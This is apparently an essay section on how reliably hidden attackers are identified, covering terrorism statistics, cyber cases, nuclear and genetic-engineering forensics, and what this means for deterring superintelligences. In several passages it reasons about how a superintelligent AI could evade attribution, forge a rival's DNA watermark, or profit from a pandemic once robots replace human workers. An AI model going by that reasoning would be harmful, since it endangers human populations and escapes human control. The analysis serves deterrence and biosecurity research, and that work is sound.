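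Another assumption of the model is that no attacker cares whether another gets punished. Among a handful of rivals, each might welcome another's destruction for something it had not done, which would make framing a rival attractive even to a party with no fear of being caught. But Baliga and colleagues note that misattribution could sometimes contain a conflict. If the victim secretly retaliates against an innocent party that cannot work out who hit it, the reprisals stop there.

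## How often have hidden attackers been identified?

A model can show how deterrence depends on the chance of catching an attacker, but estimating that chance requires past cases. The best numbers come from terrorism. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) examines whether a state could let terrorists use one of its nuclear weapons and remain anonymous. Nobody has tried this, so the paper looks at how often investigators had traced conventional terrorist attacks to a culprit.

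### Terrorist attacks

Lieber and Press used a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). Most of these attacks have no known culprit. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, puts the share with a known culprit at 40 to 45%, depending on how one codes the doubtful cases.

Attackers are identified more often when an attack kills more people. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives the identification rate as 40% for attacks that killed at most four people and 73% for those that killed more than 100. The rate was 97% (36 of 37) for attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

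Lieber and Press explain the trend by saying that countries put more effort into finding the culprit when an attack is worse. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they credit phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Innocent suspects also have a reason to help. Iran and Pakistan gave the United States intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

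These figures probably overstate how well investigators can identify hidden attackers. Terrorists often claim their attacks because they want publicity, which a state trying to stay hidden would not do. Press replies that the United States had firmly attributed the 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda before the group claimed them, but that is one case. The deadliest attacks may also tend to come from large, well-known organisations, which would raise their attribution rate even if nobody investigated them harder. The sample of 37 attacks is also small. If the true rate were 86%, there would still be about a one in forty chance of attributing at least 36 of them.

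### From the bombers to their sponsor

A state that arms terrorists risks exposure only if investigators can trace the terrorists back to it. *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that this would be easy. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group with a long record of keeping its secrets and carrying out difficult operations. Few terrorist groups have a state sponsor, and those that do typically have only one. Of the six states that sponsored such groups in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The paper concludes that a leader who understood this would be as reluctant to give terrorists a nuclear weapon as to launch one.

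A reader objected that a government might blame a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied that an Iranian official would be hanged for proposing to give two bombs to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, and then claim that a rogue commander had stolen them.

But terrorists might actually steal the material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft a more likely route to nuclear terrorism than a deliberate handover, given that the world has about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Leah adds that the supplier might be an individual, such as the renegade Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

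A very short list of suspects also makes it easier to frame one of them. If everybody expects a bomb set off by a Pakistani-backed group to have come from Pakistan, a third party that got a bomb to such a group could expect Pakistan to be blamed. Lieber and Press's point about trust counts against this, because the third party would have to rely on a group loyal to somebody else. Superintelligences that can act without human accomplices would not have that problem, and investigators would lose the link between group and sponsor that they use to identify the attacker.

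Lieber and Press also doubt that a victim would wait for certainty. They ask whether Israel, hit by a Hezbollah bomb, would spare Iran because of doubts about where the bomb came from. It probably would not, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mistakenly attacking Pakistan, which has them, would be far more dangerous, so a victim would need stronger evidence before striking.

### What nuclear forensics can trace

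Physical evidence could narrow the list of suspects. Nuclear forensics examines the mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter variants of the same element) in nuclear material. The mix depends on where the material came from and how it was processed, so investigators can use it to trace the material to a particular reactor, enrichment plant or uranium mine.

Investigators can trace a bomb's nuclear material only if they have something to compare it with. In his replies to readers of *The Sham of All Fears*, Press says that pessimists point to gaps in the American library of other countries' material. Even an exact match would show only where the material was made, not whether the government handed it over or lost it to thieves, or who carried the bomb.

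Lieber and Press think Washington worries too much about these gaps, because ordinary intelligence work accounts for the 97%. In their Belfer Center brief, they also say that officials who publicly complain about the state of nuclear forensics weaken deterrence, because enemies then overestimate their chances of staying anonymous. The advice makes sense for deterrence, but it gives officials another reason to exaggerate how well they can identify attackers.

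### Computer intrusions

No comparable success rate exists for cyberattacks, but Rid and Buchanan give a good description of how investigators work. They divide attribution into technical, operational and strategic layers. Analysts move back and forth between these layers, testing guesses about who would want the attack against evidence they find on the computers involved.

The technical traces include the network addresses an intruder used, the programs left behind and any code shared with earlier attacks. Some traces are accidental. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in an espionage program it called Careto, although most of the program's control servers were in non-Spanish-speaking countries. Rid and Buchanan warn that a sophisticated attacker can fake such clues fairly easily. A clue that an impostor would be just as likely to leave as the real culprit doesn't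 help the victim tell the two apart.

Attackers' working hours can also help identify them. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' malware stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan consider working hours easy to fake too, though the attacker then has to keep up the pretence throughout the campaign.

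Sometimes investigators link the machines to an organisation through one hacker. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, tracked a hacker who called himself "cpyy". Registration records connected the nickname to Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Hartley used the buildings, equipment and military hats in the pictures to locate the office at the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

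To identify the most careful intruders, investigators need evidence from outside the hacked computers. In 1998, the United States discovered that someone was stealing data from its defence department, NASA, its energy department and several universities. The case, known as Moonlight Maze, at first overwhelmed the FBI. The military joined in early 1999 and brought intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. This helped investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty. They conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence, because only states have enough sources of this kind.

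Finally, investigators can consider who had the motive and the means. A theft of credit card data suggests criminals, while a theft of military plans suggests a spy agency. If an attack required rare equipment for testing, as the Stuxnet worm did, few attackers could have carried it out. Motive is riskier to rely on than means, because investigators may see what they expect to see. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to Shia activists in their own country and assume, without proof, that Iran was behind it.

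They say that resources, time and the attacker's skill limit the quality of attribution. Most of the convincing evidence in the cases they examined came from an operator's mistake or lack of thought about forensics. They find this reassuring because attackers "reliably make mistakes". But they could examine only operations that somebody had discovered. A superintelligence would also presumably make fewer such mistakes, since it has no personal photos or lunch breaks to help investigators identify it.

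### Are bigger attacks easier to trace?

*Tipping the Scales* (Lindsay 2015) argues that attribution is hardest for minor attacks and gets easier as attacks get larger. A large attack needs more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to leave traces. It also does more harm, so the victim investigates harder. If this is right, the many small intrusions that go unpunished are weak evidence about whether threats can deter large attacks.

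The pattern in the terrorism data fits the part of this argument about investigation. Rid and Buchanan describe the same tendency in companies and government agencies, which often either ignore an intrusion that did no obvious damage or improve their defences without asking who was responsible.

Both halves of the argument are weaker for superintelligences. Large attacks need long preparation because people find them hard. If an AI could plan one quickly, test it in simulation and involve nobody else, it might not leave the extra traces. A victim can investigate harder only if it still has the means, so an attack that destroys most of its computing power might get little investigation despite its size. Victims also don't always recognize great harm as an attack, for example when it comes from a pathogen that might be natural.

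### Solar Sunrise, 1998

The time it takes to identify an attacker can matter as much as whether the attacker is identified at all. The intrusions later code-named Solar Sunrise, which the United States first suspected Iraq of carrying out, are unusually well documented. According to *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (Freeh, 1998), a set of memos from the director of the FBI, the Air Force first reported the intrusions to the Bureau on 3 February. By late February, investigators knew of at least 11 compromised military systems.

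Suspicion fell on Iraq for two reasons, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2023). The United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections, and the intruders reached the networks through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

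Investigators traced the intrusion back to its source. Harvard University, whose computers the intruders had passed through, handed over its records on 13 February, and a court allowed the FBI to intercept data. On 25 February, 22 days after the Air Force's report, agents searched the homes of two teenagers in California. Both confessed and provided information about an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding them. He was under arrest by 18 March.

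Twenty-two days is fast for a state. But American air strikes on Iraq were possible throughout, so Iraq was a suspect just when wrongly blaming it could have done the most harm. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious crisis political events may move faster than the investigation. The evidence against Iraq was also reasonable, since the motive, timing and route all fitted and would have raised Iraq's posterior probability in any comparison with other hostile states. The mistake was leaving bored teenagers off the list of suspects.

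### The Winter Olympics, 2018

The attackers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted false evidence. Their malware disrupted the games' computers during the opening ceremony on 9 February. Some researchers soon noticed similarities to North Korean malware, while others saw links to China or Russia.

On 24 February, 15 days after the attack, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's GRU. In early March, Kaspersky's researchers showed how part of the deception worked. Programs often carry a hidden record of the tools used to build them, and the record in the Olympic malware exactly matched the one in a known North Korean program. But it did not fit the rest of the file, so someone must have copied it in.

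The US Justice Department charged six GRU officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack, although officials had identified the attacker within about two weeks. Much of the delay in public attribution can come after investigators have reached a conclusion.

The false flag narrowly failed. The attackers could have removed this particular contradiction by forging the rest of the file to match the record. American officials answered quickly, which suggests they may have had other sources. A victim without such sources would have had to rely on the malware, which contained clues pointing to several possible attackers.

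### Nord Stream, 2022

On 26 September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Observers soon agreed that it was sabotage. Many people in the West first suspected Russia, while Russia accused Britain. Sweden and Denmark ended their investigations in February 2024 without naming a culprit.

German prosecutors continued, and on 14 October 2026, more than four years after the explosions, Serhii Kuznietsov, a 50-year-old former Ukrainian officer, became the first person to stand trial for them. According to AFP's *Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026), prosecutors say that he commanded the team that planted the charges, and that the team included several divers, a skipper and an explosives specialist.

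Serhii Kuznetsov, on trial in Hamburg over the 2022 Nord Stream explosions, denies involvement (NV, *Ukrainian soldier Serhii Kuznetsov appears in Hamburg court over 2022 pipeline explosions*, 2026). His lawyers also argue that the sabotage may not have been a crime (The Irish Times, *Nord Stream pipeline sabotage may not have been a crime*, 2026). One of them told the court that Russia had used the pipelines as a "weapon" to exert political and economic pressure. In late October, the court refused a defence request to end the trial (ABC News, *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial*, 2026).

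A conviction would establish who planted the explosives but might not establish who gave the order, and Ukraine's government has denied responsibility. The question of who gave it is awkward for Germany, one of Ukraine's main supporters in its war with Russia. Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) suggests that the trial could test that support. A victim may regret investigating if the culprit turns out to be a friend, and military retaliation is out of the question.

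The Nord Stream sabotage shows that physical attacks can be hard to attribute. The damage was huge, several capable states investigated, and the alleged attackers were a small group using a boat. Even so, enough doubt remained for years that each side could believe the explanation that suited it.

### The attacks nobody counts

All of these cases are known because somebody recognised an attack. Attacks that pass for bad luck are missing from the data, which makes investigators look better at identifying attackers than they are.

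If a victim recognises only half of the attacks against it and identifies the culprit in 97% of those, an attacker's chance of being identified is 48.5%. Counting unrecognised attacks lowers the identification rate very little for bombings, because a bomb that kills ten people rarely goes unnoticed. It could lower the rate a lot for espionage, sabotage and disease, though nobody knows by how much. According to Rid and Buchanan, researchers who studied Stuxnet after its discovery in July 2010 found that early versions had existed since November 2005. Similar operations may still be undiscovered.

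The problem gets worse if attackers who are hard to notice are also hard to identify. In a hypothetical population of 200 attacks, half are careless and half are careful.

| | Attacks | Recognised | Culprit identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless attackers | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Careful attackers | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 83 |

An analyst who sees only the recognised attacks finds that the attacker was identified in 83% of them. The rate is about 42% across all attacks and 3% for careful attackers. A superintelligence would presumably be a careful attacker, and a careful attacker that knows its own skill will use the 3% figure. Deterring it from an attack that gains it 30 would then take a punishment of more than 1,000, even if the victim always retaliates against those it identifies and never punishes the innocent.

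The public record misses successes as well as failures because governments keep part of their best attribution work secret, which makes identification look rarer than it is. The record also leaves out everyone who considered an attack but gave up because they expected to be caught. If those who went ahead were unusually good at hiding, the data understate how often a typical attacker would have been caught. If they didn't care about being caught, as is presumably true of people who die in their own attacks, the data overstate it.

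It is also hard to check whether the named culprits were the right ones. Solar Sunrise ended in confessions, which left little doubt, but most states deny accusations against them. A convincing false flag would be counted in the statistics as a solved case.

### Were identified attackers punished?

Attackers who were identified often received little punishment. The Californian teenagers received probation, according to InfoSec News' *Pentagon hacker 'Analyzer' pleads guilty*, and Tenenbaum reached a plea agreement after a long court case. The GRU officers charged over the Olympics were Russians, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. The United States attributed attacks on its banks to Iran and the Sony hack to North Korea. Both countries are far weaker than the United States, yet it responded mainly with criminal charges and sanctions.

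In 2014, Rid and Buchanan feared that attackers would stop worrying about being caught if getting caught had few consequences. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* describes how Western governments have since used sanctions, public accusations and their own operations to strengthen deterrence, while calls for more have grown.

Part of the reason is that a government can identify an attacker and still not know how to respond. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that cyberattacks often cause harm indirectly and that one operation can serve several purposes, which makes it hard to judge how much blame the attacker deserves. Retaliation is supposed to be timely, clear and proportionate, and a government will struggle to choose a proportionate response if it cannot tell how much harm the attacker intended.

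Exposure can hurt an attacker even without retaliation. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the unit stopped its activity for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until nearly 160 days after the report. Such losses matter to a spy agency that wants to keep spying, but they would hardly matter to an attacker that needed to succeed only once.

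States' mild responses to most cyberattacks may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a catastrophe. The United States began bombing Afghanistan, whose government was sheltering al-Qaeda, less than a month after the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. If a cyberattack had done comparable harm, the United States would probably have done more than indict the attackers.

Leah notes that Lieber and Press cite the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as signs of how severely the United States punishes. Iraq is a strange example, because it had not carried out the 2001 attacks. Lieber and Press observe that a key justification for invading it was the fear that it might pass weapons to terrorists. A government that expects to be invaded whether or not it attacks has less reason to hold back.

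## Could an engineered pandemic be traced to its maker?

An engineered pandemic could be harder to trace than a bomb or a computer intrusion, because new diseases also arise naturally. The victim would have to work out whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, which laboratory made the pathogen, and who ordered its release. National Defense University's *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2* points to delayed effects, confusing environmental factors and plausible denials, all of which make a threat to retaliate less credible.

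### Natural, accidental or deliberate?

*The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) divides the evidence into context, intelligence and technical forensics. Context includes who fell ill, where, and how the disease spread. If an outbreak begins during a war, suspicion falls on the warring parties, while one that begins near a laboratory working on the same organism looks more like a leak. Intelligence comes from informants, intercepted messages and surveillance. Technical forensics examines the pathogen's genes and any physical traces of its production.

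A virus's genes can be evidence of human involvement even when nobody has edited them. The influenza strain that caused the 1977 pandemic closely resembled strains from the 1950s. A virus that had spread from person to person for two decades would have changed much more, so researchers suspect this one had been stored during that time.

Editing can leave clearer traces, from a whole inserted gene to a single changed letter of genetic code. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), some methods leave nothing detectable, so a genome without traces doesn't prove that an outbreak was natural. Existing detectors of engineered pathogens also tend to recognise only one kind of alteration, and databases of natural sequences contain mislabelled engineered ones.

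Natural outbreaks are also far more common than attacks. Suppose that one serious outbreak in 100 is an attack, and that investigators find something odd that is 20 times as likely in an attack as in a natural outbreak. The probability of an attack then rises to only about 17%. To be 75% sure, the victim would need evidence that is about 300 times as likely in an attack.

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but outside scientists could not investigate there, and some found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin conceded that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims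 had been just before the outbreak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. Somebody with access to the city could have done this ordinary epidemiology in 1979, but an admission took 13 years because the Soviet government controlled the site.

Sverdlovsk was an accident, but a leak that crossed a border could look like an attack. A victim that retaliates for leaks raises r0, the chance that a party is punished without having attacked. This weakens deterrence, although it gives rivals a reason to run safer laboratories.

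Investigators can also miss a deliberate attack in an open society. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon caused 751 cases of *Salmonella* poisoning, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. Relations between the cult and its neighbours were already hostile, so a motive was easy to see, but health officials who interviewed patients and inspected restaurants at first blamed poor hygiene among the staff. The attack was discovered only a year later, after the cult's leader fell out with some of his aides and publicly accused them. Police then searched the commune and found a matching strain in its laboratory.

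The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that the virus was more likely to have come from research than from nature. In June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided the information the group had asked for. In December 2025, six years after the first known cases, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included the pandemic among outbreaks whose origins had been hard to determine.

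American intelligence agencies agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon, so the serious disagreement is over whether the pandemic began naturally or by accident. If it had begun during a military crisis, the same gaps in the evidence could have supported an accusation of attack. Lewis and colleagues warn that if a state mistakenly believed it was the victim of a biological attack, the consequences could be catastrophic.

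### Which laboratory made it?

Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their training, habits and materials influence which one they choose. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, found that a combination of individually common choices can reveal the designer. They trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories, taken from Addgene, a repository through which researchers share plasmids, small rings of DNA widely used in genetic engineering.

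*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) used a larger version of the same collection, with 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. Many laboratories had contributed too few plasmids for a program to learn their style, so Alley and colleagues put all those with fewer than ten into a single category called "Unknown Engineered". That left 1,314 possible answers, of which 1,313 were named laboratories. They also kept plasmids that derived from one another together in either the training data or the test data, so that the program could not succeed merely by matching a test plasmid to a close relative it had trained on. Besides the DNA, the program received a few simple facts about each plasmid, such as the temperature at which its host grows.

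The Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, a public competition held in 2020, reused this dataset. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) report in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* that 299 teams submitted entries. In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) matched DNA fragments directly instead of using a neural network.

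| Classifier | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Challenge winner, in Crook and colleagues | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined, in Crook and colleagues | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The top-ten figures slightly overstate how well teams identified laboratories, because teams could improve their scores by nearly always including "Unknown Engineered", the largest category, among their ten guesses. Among the best tenth of teams, though, accuracy on the named laboratories alone was only 0.7 percentage points lower.

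A victim deciding whether to retaliate needs a probability of guilt that it can trust, and a high score does not guarantee one. A classifier is well calibrated if, whenever it gives a laboratory a 90% probability, that laboratory is the right one 90% of the time. Alley and colleagues reduced the average error in their classifier's probabilities from 4.7 percentage points to 1.6, with a small drop in accuracy. Among the four prizewinning entries in the competition, one had an average error of 3.4 points, but the other three averaged 23.5. If such a program were overconfident, a stated 95% might correspond to a true probability closer to 70%, which could lead a victim to retaliate well below its threshold.

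These classifiers may be more useful for clearing suspects than for proving guilt. Crook and colleagues measured how many candidates a list must contain to include the right laboratory 99% of the time. The best earlier classifier needed 898 names out of 1,314, and the four prizewinners combined needed 177. An investigator could therefore set aside more than 1,100 candidates with about a 1% chance of discarding the right one. Clearing innocent parties lowers r0, so it helps deterrence even if nobody identifies the culprit.

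### Laboratories outside the catalogue

Every laboratory in these tests had published its work under its own name. Lewis and colleagues describe such engineers as operating "in the clear" and warn that the results may not hold for an attacker who hides. An attacker might try to disguise its methods or imitate another laboratory's. Lewis and colleagues note that these attempts could leave traces of their own, and that nobody yet knows whether attackers or investigators would have the advantage.

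A classifier can also identify only the laboratories in its training data. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observes that laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are absent from repositories such as Addgene, and secret weapons laboratories do not contribute to them. If there is an even chance that a pathogen came from a laboratory outside the training data, a classifier that is right 82% of the time for laboratories in the data would be right only 41% of the time overall. In the other cases, it might still confidently choose an innocent laboratory or the catch-all category.

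Plasmids also differ from whole pathogens. Few engineered pathogen genomes are public, so the Bulletin expects classifiers trained mainly on plasmids to have limited accuracy on pathogens at best. It suggests starting with viral vectors, which are viruses modified to deliver genes without reproducing. Addgene has just over 1,000, but a good classifier would probably need ten to a hundred times as many. The Bulletin also recommends collecting sequences from high-containment laboratories. Such a collection would be dangerous, and governments might have to keep the data and the research secret.

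In a real outbreak, investigators would not know at first whether anyone had engineered the organism. Lewis and colleagues warn that a program built to identify an organism's engineer might name one even for a natural pathogen. A victim that relied on the program could then wrongly accuse a particular rival of making the pathogen.

It may be possible to identify a secret laboratory's country without identifying the laboratory, because it probably shares methods with others nearby. Alley and colleagues tested a simple program on plasmids from 33 countries other than the United States. It ranked the right country first 75.8% of the time and put it in the top ten 96.7% of the time, though always guessing the ten most common countries would have included the right one 83.8% of the time. The program was less accurate for countries with few examples, and a secretive state would probably have few.

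More recent work has focused on processing data faster. In the second round of a 2026 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of simulated data for signs that someone had released or manipulated a pathogen. DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) quotes an official describing the best methods as orders of magnitude better than current tools, but it gives no accuracy figure comparable with the earlier results.

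American advisers still treat biological attribution as something the country has to build. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) call for a national reference library of engineering signatures covering laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens, and for tools that can recognise organisms designed largely by AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also recommends investing in ways to tell natural sequences from AI-generated ones.

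One such method is to have AI systems mark the DNA they write. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) describes a hidden pattern that a program adds as it writes a sequence, which anyone with the right key can detect. In tests with two DNA-writing models, the detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each, even after one letter of the DNA was changed. The rate of false positives on ordinary sequences was probably below 0.85%. That is low enough for the method to support other evidence but not to search a large database, where even a 0.5% rate would flag 5,000 of every million unmarked sequences. The method also works only if the designer uses a model that adds the mark. A superintelligence planning an attack would be very unlikely to mark its own DNA, though it might want to forge a rival's mark if it could steal the key.

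### Who ordered it?

In the autumn of 2001, somebody sent letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died. The letters carried Islamist slogans, and some American politicians suspected Iraq. But the strain pointed to laboratory stocks, and the FBI eventually traced the anthrax to a flask at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland.

More than 100 people had access to material from that flask. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist who turned out to be innocent and received a settlement of several million dollars. It then focused on another scientist, Bruce Ivins, who killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI closed the case in 2010 and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. In 2011, a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and found that the genetic evidence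 was consistent with the anthrax having come from the flask but did not prove it. Alley and colleagues quote the committee's conclusion that "it is not possible to reach a definitive conclusion" from the scientific evidence alone, and they put the cost of the investigation at $100 million.

If the anthrax letters had arrived in Moscow instead of Washington, equally good laboratory work would have implicated the US Army. On the FBI's account, the spores did come from an Army flask, but the Army was not responsible for the attack. Nuclear forensics has the same limit, since tracing material to its source doesn't show who used it. Lewis and colleagues say that an organism's designer may not be the one who misuses it, although finding the designer can still provide a lead.

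Even after investigators identify a laboratory, they depend mostly on people to learn who ordered the attack. The Rajneeshee case was solved because a leader turned on his aides, and Sverdlovsk because a new president admitted what an old regime had denied. A superintelligence that ran its own automated laboratory would have no aides, so no falling-out with them could expose it. It would still need equipment, raw materials and a building, all of which might leave records. The watermarking paper mentions a proposal to store data on manufactured genes in repositories that investigators could search in an emergency. Such records could expose an attacker that bought DNA from outside, but not one that made everything itself.

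In the solved cases, attribution took between one and 13 years. COVID-19 reached most of the world within about three months. If an attacker expects to be beyond its victim's reach within a year, the prospect of being correctly identified in the seventh year will not deter it. An attacker that has to live alongside its victim for decades has more reason to fear being identified late.

### How much would attribution deter?

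Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the 2020 paper, estimates that effective attribution would reduce future bioweapons activity by 10% to 25%. His estimate appears in an essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a 2024 collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He gets the upper figure by guessing that about half of the appeal of such weapons is that a state could use them covertly, and that attribution could remove at most half of that.

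Attribution does not reduce the other half of the appeal, which does not depend on anonymity. A state that wants a "poor man's atomic bomb" has to let its enemies know that it has one, and terrorists often want credit for an attack. Lewis also doubts that the states most tempted by bioweapons will calculate carefully, because personal dictatorships are prone to misjudgement and secret programmes escape outside criticism. He expects more from intelligence that exposes a programme before anyone uses its weapons, since this can also deter states that are secretly developing weapons they intend to reveal later.

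These numbers are one expert's guesses about human states, and both the covert share and the fraction of it that attribution prevents could be different for superintelligences. Rivals able to destroy each other would have little reason to attack openly, so the covert share might be nearer 90%. If attribution still prevented half of that, it would prevent 45% of all the activity. If superintelligent attackers hid so well that attribution prevented only a tenth of the covert share, it would prevent 9%. The result depends far more on how well attackers can hide from investigators than on how much they value secrecy.

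Lewis argues that attribution can discourage even an attacker who could evade it. Avoiding detection costs money and limits the weapon's design, perhaps making it less destructive or less ready for use. He calls this "deterrence by difficulty", which is a form of denial. This might discourage a struggling state programme, but it would presumably matter much less to a superintelligence with ample resources.

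He also thinks victims should demonstrate some of their forensic ability and keep the rest secret. An attacker who could defeat every published method might then still worry about the unpublished ones. This works only if the attacker has good reason to believe unpublished methods exist. Superintelligent rivals might estimate one another's hidden abilities from what they could do themselves, which would leave less room for bluffing.

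Finally, the victim must be able to act on what it finds. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States hinted that it might use nuclear weapons if Iraq attacked its forces with chemical or biological ones. A state that strong can act once it is convinced who attacked it, but a weaker victim has to persuade allies or international bodies, so it needs better evidence and may have to reveal how it obtained that evidence. Most current classifiers cannot explain their answers, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, governments are unlikely to impose sanctions based on such a program's output. Wang and colleagues' method is easier to defend because it shows which pieces of DNA led to its answer.

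### Would the disease come back to the attacker?

A pathogen that spreads easily might deter its own use. In the same collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal consider future pathogens that are highly lethal, highly transmissible and able to evade immunity. If a state released one on the other side of the world, it would probably reach that state's own citizens and leaders. No state that cared about either would use it. Other states would know this, so the weapon would also be useless as a threat, and no state would need to build one just because a rival had. Curran and Eyal therefore propose simply making sure that every state understands this argument and knows that the others do.

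If they are right, poor attribution matters less for the worst pandemics than for other hidden attacks. The disease would also harm the attacker, so the attacker would expect to gain less from attacking even if nobody could identify it.

The obvious way for an attacker to protect its own people is a vaccine. Curran and Eyal answer that even if a state could protect 97% of its people, the other 3% might die. In a country of 100 million, that would be three million deaths, and the state would also lose trading partners. They concede that this argument fails if the state is facing genocide, or if its vaccine is good enough to reduce the toll to a small fraction of a percent. They conclude that beyond a certain point, better vaccines make pandemic weapons more usable. Rich states, isolated islands and governments able to impose long shutdowns might also expect to suffer less than their enemies.

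A state could still make the threat believable by seeming not to care about its own people, but Curran and Eyal think it would need a long and damaging record of recklessness to convince anyone. It could instead build a doomsday device that released the pathogen automatically in response to an attack. A false alarm would then kill the state's own people too. If the state kept an off switch to prevent this, its rivals would expect it to use the switch and so would not believe the threat.

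Curran and Eyal are writing about states. Whether their argument extends to a superintelligence depends largely on whom it serves. One that faithfully served a government would have to count deaths among that government's citizens as its own losses. But it might also be able to design a far better vaccine than human scientists could, and their argument doesn't hold for an attacker with such a vaccine.

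A superintelligence acting for itself cannot catch a disease, but it may still depend on people. As long as humans run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines, a pandemic that killed most of them could shut it down. This risk would deter it much as the risk to its own population deters a state. The deterrent would disappear once robots could do this work.

Superintelligences are immune to disease, so a pandemic could damage a rival only through the people who maintained it or whom it served. A superintelligence would therefore be most tempted to release one if it had automated its supplies before its rivals had, and would have little to gain if it and its rivals relied equally on human workers.

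### Would an attacker give itself away by preparing?

An attacker that wants to protect its own side has to do so before the disease arrives, which might expose it. Vaccinating a whole population against an unknown disease involves factories, clinics and millions of witnesses. Curran and Eyal doubt that any state could secretly develop a highly effective vaccine and distribute it to everyone. Even if the attacker managed it, the victim could notice afterwards that one country had hardly suffered.

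Suppose an attacking state has an 80% chance of coming through the pandemic strikingly well, and an innocent one has a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is 8. If the victim initially thought there was a 20% chance that a particular state was the attacker, seeing that state come through strikingly well would raise the probability to about 67%. This evidence is considerable and takes no laboratory to gather, but the resulting probability is still below both a 75% and a 99% threshold.

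The ratio of 8 is also on the high side, because a country can do well for innocent reasons. It might be remote, have good hospitals, or have closed its borders early. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to have vaccines, protective equipment and emergency factories ready before the next outbreak. If it took their advice and had few casualties, it would look guiltier than a country that had neglected its defences. Treating good preparation as a sign of guilt would punish states for protecting themselves and make it easier for a hidden attacker to frame them. Finding that a country had a vaccine for that specific pathogen before the outbreak would be much stronger evidence than low casualties.

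An attacker might also protect only its leaders, which would involve fewer witnesses but leave its population exposed. The leaders might accept this if they cared about no one else, but a state would still lose its workforce and army.

A superintelligence acting for itself needs no vaccine. If the other suspects are also machines, they will all survive the disease, so their survival won't help identify the attacker. The attacker might prepare in other ways, by stockpiling spare parts or replacing its human workers with robots. But an innocent superintelligence that feared a natural pandemic or wanted cheaper labour would do the same.

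## Can slow sabotage be told apart from accident?

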